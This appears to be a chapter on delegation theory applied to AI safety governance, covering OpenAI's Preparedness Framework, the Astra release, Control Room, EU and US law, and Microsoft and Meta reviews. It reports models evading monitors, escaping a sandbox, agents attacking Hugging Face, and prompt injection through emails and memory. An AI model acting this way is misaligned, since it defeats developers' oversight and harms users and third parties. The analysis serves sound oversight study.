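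Dessein identifies cases in which the centre should instead give control to an intermediary. In a company, this might be a safety engineer who works in the product division but reports to the central team. This engineer may want a slightly higher limit than the centre does, but a lower one than the product team does.

These results assume that the engineering team reports only what suits it. Inside a company, the central safety team can often check. If it can read the logs itself, the engineering team cannot exaggerate much, and asking for a report is more useful than it is in the model. This is a reason to give the safety team access to the data even when it leaves the decision to the engineering team.

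A centre also has to keep its promise not to interfere below the ceiling, even when it dislikes a particular choice and is tempted to overrule it. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied a centre that deals with one team after another over many periods, so that its behaviour now affects how later teams treat it. Delegation up to a threshold was again the best arrangement for small biases. But if a central team promises freedom up to $1,900 and then overrules someone at $1,700, the next team may go back to telling it what it wants to hear.

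### Giving the team a reason to find out

The purchasing team in the example sees the right limit without any effort. Real teams have to run tests, read logs and interview users, and they will do less of this if the results cannot affect the decision. Ball and Gao study a team that at first knows no more than the centre and has to work to learn the facts. Giving such a team more freedom has the added benefit of giving it more reason to do that work.

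Their solution, when the team's bias is small, is for the centre to keep the ceiling but also forbid the choices around the team's default. Suppose b is 0.1. A team that has done no testing would pick $1,600, which is the average plus its $100 bias. The centre bars everything from just above $1,500 to a little over $1,700. A team that skips the tests can no longer choose $1,600, and the nearest permitted limit is $1,500. A team that runs the tests may find that the right limit is well outside the barred range, where it can choose what it wants.

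The example also shows why Ball and Gao find that the centre can prefer a slightly biased team to an unbiased one, at least for some costs of gathering information. If the biased team learns nothing, it ends up at $1,500, which it dislikes but which is the centre's own best guess. This penalises the team for not learning and leaves the centre no worse off. An unbiased team would choose $1,500 by default, so moving it away from that figure would be as bad for the centre as for the team.

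Companies are unlikely to write a limit with a gap in it based on this model, and the gap would look absurd to anyone who had just established that $1,600 was correct. A more practical version would allow a small pilot or a full launch but forbid a half-sized launch that nobody has investigated. More generally, a centre that takes over a decision may lose information it was counting on the team to collect.

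### Who learns the answers

Besides bias, another reason to divide decisions is that nobody can know everything, even when everyone wants the same thing. Training every engineer to answer every safety question would be wasteful. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed why organisations with this problem tend to form layers. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This works well when it is hard to find out who can solve an unusual problem, because a stuck worker only has to ask the next level up.

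Suppose front-line teams run into 1,000 safety questions a month and each central expert can answer 50. If 10% of the questions are new to the teams, the experts receive 100 and the company needs two of them. If 30% are new, it needs six. Each additional five percentage points of new questions requires one more expert.

The share of new questions can rise faster than a company can hire experts. If an AI system gets new tools and the share goes from 10% to 30% while the company still has two experts, the backlog reaches 200 questions after one month and 600 after three. Teams then either release nothing until they get an answer or make decisions that the company meant to reserve for experts, at the time when the system is least familiar.

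The company can hire more experts or teach the teams more answers. An expert who handles 50 questions in a month of about 150 working hours spends about three hours on each, so a question that comes up 25 times a month takes about 75 expert hours. Teaching the answer to 60 engineers at half an hour each takes 30 hours, so the training saves time within the first month. For a question that comes up once a year, the same training would take about ten times as many hours as asking the expert. The questions worth teaching change over time, as unusual questions become routine and the experts write down the answers.

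There is some evidence that real organisations behave this way. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* tested a model of this type on confidential records from thousands of American law offices in the 1992 Census of Services. As markets grew and lawyers specialised, more of them worked in hierarchies, with more associates under each partner. The study provides evidence about how firms use scarce expertise, but it did not measure whether clients received better advice, and it did not examine product safety.

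For safety decisions, the weakest assumption is that workers recognise the problems they can't handle. An engineer who mistakes a new problem for a familiar one will apply the familiar answer instead of asking an expert. If teams recognise only 70 of the 100 new questions, the two experts appear to have spare time, while the other 30 questions get answers that nobody has checked. A short queue may therefore mean that the teams are well trained or that they are failing to spot new problems, and the central team has to sample routine decisions to find out which.

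### When managers overrule a test

All of this is theory, and it doesn't show how people use discretion when they have it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied hiring managers at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers in jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked.

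The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. This mattered because workers left these firms often, and each departure meant recruiting and training someone else.

The researchers then counted how often each manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went without a job. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those hires should have been at least as good. The researchers concluded that many of the exceptions came from bias or mistakes rather than better information.

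The comparison has some weaknesses. Managers weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways, such as by running a less pleasant workplace. The records also show who started work, not who received an offer, so a green applicant who turned the job down would look like one the manager had passed over. Length of stay is only one part of being a good employee, though the more limited data on productivity gave no sign that managers were trading longer stays for higher productivity. An average can also hide a manager whose exceptions were all excellent.

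The study is good evidence that experienced people sometimes overrule a rule when they don't know better, but it is much weaker evidence about AI safety. The hiring test drew on data about many similar workers, and the firms learned within months how each hire had turned out. A release rule for a new AI system may rest on a handful of tests and someone's guess, and when an override prevents a disaster, there is no record of what it prevented. Where decisions are frequent and outcomes visible, as with limits on routine orders, a company can copy the method directly by logging every override with its reason and later comparing the results with cases where staff followed the rule. If the overrides do worse, the company has a reason to give staff less discretion.

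### Where the delegation model misleads

Squared error gives large mistakes more weight than small ones, but perhaps not nearly enough. In the purchasing example, an error ten times as large counts as a hundred times as bad. If a large overshoot lets a criminal empty the company's account, or lets an AI system cause irreversible harm, it could really be millions of times as bad.

Suppose that any limit more than $300 too high adds a loss of 1, equal to the squared error of a limit that is $1,000 off. With b at 0.1 nothing changes, because the team never overshoots by that much. With b at 0.4, the team's limit under the $1,600 ceiling is more than $300 too high in 30% of cases, which raises the average loss from 0.075 to 0.375. The centre's uninformed choice of $1,500 overshoots by more than $300 in 20% of cases, for an average loss of 0.283. A cautious central choice of $1,300 never does,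 and its average loss is only 0.123.

If the centre made that $1,300 a ceiling, a team with a bias of $400 would always choose the full $1,300, so the centre would in effect be making the choice. Bounded delegation therefore remains attractive for a catastrophic risk only if the team's bias is small compared with the margin for error and the team knows the facts. In a novel situation the team may know no more than the centre, and its choice would then be as uninformed as the centre's and also biased.

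The model also treats the centre's preferences as the company's, but a central team that expects blame for incidents may prefer limits that are too low. Suppose it would set every limit $200 below what is best for the company, while the front-line team would set it $100 above. The centre then sees the front-line team's limits as $300 too high, and the ceiling that best fits the centre's preferences is $1,500. With that ceiling, the company's average loss is 0.046, compared with 0.01 if the front-line team chose freely. In this example the company would be better off without the ceiling, even though the centre is acting reasonably given what it wants.

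The central safety team can also be biased towards too little caution. If its head reports to an executive who has promised investors a launch this quarter, the team may face the same pressure to launch as the front-line team and set the limit on risk too high. A second approval from the central team then adds little caution.

The centre and the team may both overlook harm to outsiders. Suppose the purchasing agent's mistaken orders cost small suppliers money that the company never has to repay, and that counting their losses would make the right limit $300 lower in every case. The team has a bias of 0.1, and the centre sets its usual ceiling of $1,900. The company calculates an average loss of 0.0087, but the loss is 0.147 when the suppliers are included. The best ceiling counting everyone's losses would be $1,300, which would halve that loss, but neither the centre nor the team has a reason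 to propose it unless a law, a contract or the threat of a lawsuit makes the company pay.

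## Which decisions do AI developers and the law reserve for the centre?

Frontier developers reserve a few decisions for company leadership: whether a new model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, whether those safeguards work well enough, and whether to release the model. A mistake in any of these decisions could hurt many people outside the company. OpenAI's policy for such risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A refund agent that overpays customers would fall far below that threshold, even at a very large retailer.

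### How a model comes before the centre

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three types of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each type has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving someone with only basic training meaningful help towards making a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it could create an unprecedented danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do harm before any customer has used it.

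The first decision is whether the framework covers a deployment. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release and to any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even one for internal use. It also applies it to significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as major new features, if the earlier safety reports no longer apply. Fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that stayed below High ordinarily need nothing further. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides unclear cases. But a product team has to notice that a case is unclear before the SAG can rule on it. Garicano's theory of layered organisations has the same weakness, because it depends on workers recognising the problems they cannot handle.

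Covered models then go through automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, so the scores are rules in Kaplow's sense. The SAG is not bound by them. It considers how reliable the tests are and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model, so its finding rests on a standard. Screening models by score lets the group spend its time on those that score high, but a flawed test could let a dangerous model through with little discussion. OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

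If a model crosses a threshold, staff also write a report on how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well these work and how much risk remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI wants the group to keep such requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

### Who can overrule whom

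The SAG makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk for the company. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them.

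This makes one identifiable person answerable for each release and prevents a divided committee from blocking an urgent decision by failing to agree. But a SAG member who hopes for another term has some reason to avoid recommendations the chief executive is likely to reject. The board is more independent, but the framework does not require it to approve a release beforehand. It can reverse a decision after launch and withdraw the model, but it cannot undo harm already done.

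OpenAI makes it harder to overrule the SAG quietly. It promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Any employee can also report a suspected violation of the framework.

Leadership's power to accept remaining risk is in effect a power to grant exceptions. The framework also contains a more specific exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The condition about overall risk is the hardest for outsiders to check, because it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how much risk a second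 dangerous model would add.

### The release of Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, for its cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company reached that rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected web browser. It found previously unknown flaws, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

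Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Events in 2026 were less orderly. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for which it had set new security requirements. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was at Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It released the model two days later.

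Whether OpenAI kept to its rule depends on when the halt should have started. The framework calls for extra safeguards as soon as the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but it is less clear whether the halt also starts then or only at the formal finding. If a forecast is enough, the smaller-scale work on Astra in August required a finished Critical standard. OpenAI had its new safeguards in place by the time the halt applied if only the formal finding triggers it. OpenAI had to interpret a rule that would have delayed its own work.

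The evidence for release was substantial but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get round its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted a model to attack the systems around it instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that the lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

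Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a designee therefore accepted a risk that the company could not measure well. OpenAI used "we" throughout the announcement and did not name the person who made the decision or describe the SAG's recommendation. Outsiders can examine much of the evidence for the decision but cannot tell whether leadership followed the SAG's advice.

The central requirements also changed daily work at OpenAI. Before staff could widely use Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to what its developers intend, and a period of restricted use. OpenAI monitored Astra whenever it was used with tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop a job. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Few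 research teams would give up that much capacity voluntarily, which is one reason to require it centrally.

### A framework under revision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI had left out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on deployment.

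The May framework is more specific about who may propose changes to it: the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. Engineers and product managers are not on the list, so if a rule doesn't fit their work, they have to persuade someone who is to propose a change. Hale and Borys recommend nearly the reverse, that the people who follow a rule should help keep it up to date.

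In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document that largely dates from 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should be required to have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

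OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews between a model's research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. Reviewers may take their conclusions to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board's safety committee oversees the process. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviewed every covered deployment. If review teams can now choose whether to involve the SAG, they have gained some control over a decision that used to belong to the centre, though the new wording doesn't prove that the SAG now sees fewer cases.

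### Other developers' decision-makers

Other frontier developers have similar policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight, though each company organises these differently. The table compares OpenAI's arrangement with four policies from 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

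| Company | Who prepares the case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group recommends | The chief executive or a designee |
| Anthropic | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards, with comments from experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Staff write a response plan and a safety case | Corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council |
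| Microsoft | Staff recommend deployment and argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from several fields as needed | A leadership team |

All five companies leave the final decision to people inside the company. The main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is that Anthropic has a safety official who helps make the decision instead of only advising. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also had to show their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the board's members, before going ahead. Anthropic kept the officer when it rewrote the policy as version 3 in 2026.

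A shared decision is a stronger check only if the two people making it have different reasons for their views. In 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He knows the models well and has the standing to disagree with the chief executive. But he helps to lead the research that produces the models, so he may share the bias towards release that the post is meant to correct. A compliance officer from outside research would be less prone to that bias, but would know the models less well and have less standing to disagree with the chief executive.

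Companies' policies are hard to compare because they use such different terms. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore applied the same 65 criteria to the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. The criteria come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some are weighted more heavily than others.

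The study rated what each company's framework commits it to do, so a precise promise about who may approve a release should earn more credit than a vague one. The ratings don't measure careful work that a company has never written down, or whether anyone kept a promise. The overall score also depends on the weights, so a company with good tests but no independent oversight will score higher if testing counts for more. The ratings are most useful for finding gaps in the documents, such as a risk for which no person is responsible.

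### A test that went around the gate

A clear approval rule does not help if a product team goes ahead without approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In 2024, Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that some OpenAI employees believed the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4.

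Microsoft at first denied the tests had used GPT-4. After publication, it told the newspaper that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, and said the board had approved it later.

The case doesn't show why the rule failed to stop the test. Someone may have decided to ignore the board. Or the Bing engineers may have seen a small trial as ordinary product work, since search companies constantly try new results on a fraction of their users. If so, they and the board had different ideas of what counted as a release, and a definition that included small trials would have helped more than stricter punishment. The board's later approval is poor evidence that the test was safe, because the board knew by then how it had turned out.

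OpenAI has since built a gate that does not depend on anyone remembering to ask. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for its research systems. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher who wants to run AI agents must link the job to an approved safety case.
2. The job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it along with every request for output from a model.
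3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room withdraws the permission, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is decentralised and changes too often to hold a critical safeguard. Researchers can therefore change their experiments freely while the centre controls the one service they all need. The retailer has the same reason to put its refund limit in the payment system instead of the agent's instructions.

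Control Room can enforce a bad decision as well as a good one, so if someone approves a weak safety case, every request from that job will pass the check. A false alarm can also stop useful work, and if the central service breaks down, all research that depends on it stops. OpenAI evidently considers this less dangerous than letting agents run unsupervised.

### What the law makes companies assign

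If the law required none of these arrangements, companies could change or drop them whenever they liked. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

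Of all these texts, the Code goes furthest in telling a company how to divide responsibility. Signatories commit to assign four tasks, in a division that resembles the "three lines" model of corporate risk management:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body, which supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- Ownership goes to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents, and pass parts of this work to managers below them.
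- Support and monitoring goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for the company's core business.
- Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or the independent body whether the arrangements are adequate. Outside assessors may help.

The Code therefore assigns ownership of a model's risk to the head of product who wants to launch it, rather than to the central safety team. This should reduce the temptation to treat safety as somebody else's job. A separate executive checks the work because the head of product still wants the launch. In the terms of the delegation model, the Code leaves responsibility with the people who know most, despite their bias, and adds someone with less reason to share it.

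OpenAI's public documents only partly show how it has filled these roles. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI Ireland responsible for complying with the Code and has that company's board oversee risk for EU purposes. It does not name an executive responsible for each risk, but it is a public summary, so regulators may have seen a more detailed version.

California leaves the choice of roles to the company. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they review risks before deployment and which internal governance practices they use to carry it out. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI uses its May framework to meet this duty.

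A law like this makes a company's promises legally binding. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, informed by recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and outside experts "as available and appropriate". A prosecutor would struggle to show that releasing a model without the SAG's advice broke that promise. If the framework instead required a written SAG recommendation for every release, a missing document would be enough to prove a violation. Companies may become more reluctant to write such precise rules now that breaking them can lead to a lawsuit.

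California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety and accountability. These are allegations, but the case could lead a court to examine how OpenAI made its decisions in practice.

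New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A company that needs several committees to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report may miss the deadline, so the law also gives companies a reason to let front-line staff reach the centre quickly.

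### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The EU Code's requirement for a separate monitoring executive is relevant to a change at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to a *Financial Times* report described in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. OpenAI reportedly gave this work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

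OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded its Preparedness team. It said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both OpenAI and the newspaper say that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

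Specialists who work alongside researchers can learn about a new capability early enough to change the training, and they understand the experiments better than a distant reviewer. But the risks overlap, so someone needs to review them together. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills might get past the company's safeguards and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. A biological-risk team that checks only its own tests could approve a safeguard that the same model can disable. A shared head of safety can prevent this if she receives every team's results and has enough staff to compare them.

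The head of safety's independence depends on whom she reports to. If she reports to the executive in charge of research, that executive controls her budget and career, even though she may need to stop one of the research projects. The safety staff might still give honest advice, and might even have more influence because researchers know and trust them. But the arrangement would be hard to call independent monitoring under the EU Code, which keeps that task away from executives who run the core business. OpenAI could answer the objection by also letting the head of safety report directly to the board's safety committee.

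### A voluntary accord and outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which resemble the assurance and oversight tasks in the EU Code. But the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and political pressure rather than a fine.

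The accord has nevertheless had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and ITPro reports that the company linked these agreements to its commitments under the accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Depending on their task, the evaluators may see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

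Apollo's terms give some idea of how independent this work can be. The newsletter writer thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

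That last condition matters for questions about authority. If a researcher told Apollo that a manager had overruled a safety objection in a meeting, and there was no written record, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish this, although it could tell readers that its conclusions were limited. Outside evaluators can test a model themselves, but they depend much more on the company for evidence about who made a decision and why.

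thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers the four evaluators good choices. He argues, however, that they fall short of a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Access that OpenAI grants according to each evaluator's task lets the company influence which problems an outsider can find. An evaluator with an employee's access could follow an unexpected lead into another team's records without first asking for permission.

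## Which decisions do product and engineering teams make themselves?

Release boards at frontier developers decide on whole models. Most decisions about an AI product come later and are much smaller, such as which calendar an assistant may edit or how readily a filter blocks a picture, and no board could review them all. Microsoft uses a form of bounded delegation, in which product teams make these decisions under a company-wide standard and send uses on a set list to a central office. Meta has automated much of the review.

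### One standard, many product teams

Microsoft has just rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Some requirements apply to every AI model, platform and application, and others only to particular cases such as agents. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the standard, so at least some of the people who must follow it had a part in writing it, as Hale and Borys recommend.

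Product teams apply the standard. A team answers a few factual questions about what it is building, and software uses the answers to determine which requirements apply. Colleagues in the product group, known as responsible AI champions, help with the daily work. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, or about 48 a week.

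A case also goes to the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's central group, if foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alarm at an industrial site
- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras in public places that could limit people's freedom to assemble

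These triggers are standards in Kaplow's sense, because someone has to judge what counts as "significant". They also cover misuse, so a team can't skip the review just because its own purpose is harmless. Microsoft counted more than 450 sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026, almost a quarter of the total since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems Microsoft was building for particular customers.

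### What the central review changed

Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for its user, needed a sensitive-use review because it can act by itself. The central reviewers and Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, identified several risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or email that the agent might follow. The product team then tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork requires the user's approval for any action that sends or changes something, unless the user already gave permission in the original request. The product team decides, through how it builds the agent, whether a request like "deal with my inbox" gives permission to send twenty replies.

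Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions, went through the same kind of review. One risk was that the product would answer without knowing enough. A user with a sore calf may not think to mention that they have just got off a long flight, which could mean the pain is much more serious. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. For both products, the central office helped identify the risks and the product team worked out how to address them.

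It is harder to tell how much the reviews changed, because Microsoft gives no figures for cases that the office refused, delayed or sent back, and it doesn't separate the safeguards that reviewers asked for from those the teams had already planned. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, the company claimed in 2023 to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, but outsiders can't work out how often it does this.

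Teams also settle many safety questions during testing. While working on the image generator MAI-Image-1, the developers found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the prompt didn't mention them. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. A company-wide standard can require protection for children, but the people who test the model are much more likely to identify specific cases like this one.

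### Meta's automated reviews

Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's reviews of new features for risks to privacy, to minors and from misleading or toxic content. An update could not go out to billions of users until they approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents, including a slide that described the new process:

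1. The product team completes a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for each.
3. The team confirms that it has met the requirements, and can then launch.

People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those where the team wanted more advice. But review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide when to ask for it.

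Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts can be true, because some changes in these areas carry almost no risk, such as changing the colour of a button in teenagers' accounts. The dispute is about who decides that a change is low-risk.

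Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained about "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which quoted him in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. EMARKETER, citing the technology news site The Information, noted that privacy teams might also lose their say over delaying launches. If that happened, it could matter more than the automation, because reviewers who can't delay a launch can only give advice.

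Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger had seen some earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks, though he accepted that automation could streamline reviews up to a point. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automated reviews could cut duplicated work as long as people checked the systems.

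In the delegation model's terms, the questionnaire is a report from a biased team. Meta's audits could counter this bias if auditors examine the product as well as the team's answers.

The plan made an exception for the European Union, where Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and data. Comparing the problems that emerged after launch in Europe with those elsewhere would be a reasonable test of the new process, although European law also affects which products Meta launches there.

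In March 2026, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that in most cases AI does "a first pass". The system fills in forms, finds the relevant requirements and scans product plans for problems before testing begins. Experts double-check for accuracy and focus on the most novel and high-impact cases.

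This sounds like more human involvement than the 2025 slide described. Meta may have brought people back into ordinary reviews, or "double checking" may mean auditing a sample. Protti doesn't say what share of projects a person sees. He claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate from before or after the change. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports Meta's statement that it invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, but spending doesn't show how many problems the reviews catch.

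### Who notices that a case is new?

Meta and Microsoft both want experts to handle new kinds of risk but, like OpenAI, rely on other people to spot them first. On Meta's 2025 slide, that was the product team's job. Microsoft's factual questions require less judgement, since engineers can more reliably say whether their agent sends emails than whether it "raises new risks". But people can only write questions about risks they have already thought of.

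Suppose teams use the retailer's questionnaire to report whether a change involves payments, new personal data or children. The refund team adds a memory to its agent so that it can recall a customer's earlier complaints. The agent already handles payments under an approved limit, collects no new data and doesn't serve children, so the software classes the change as routine. The team has answered every question truthfully but missed a danger. A customer later tells the agent that a supervisor has promised her automatic refunds, and the agent stores the claim as a fact.

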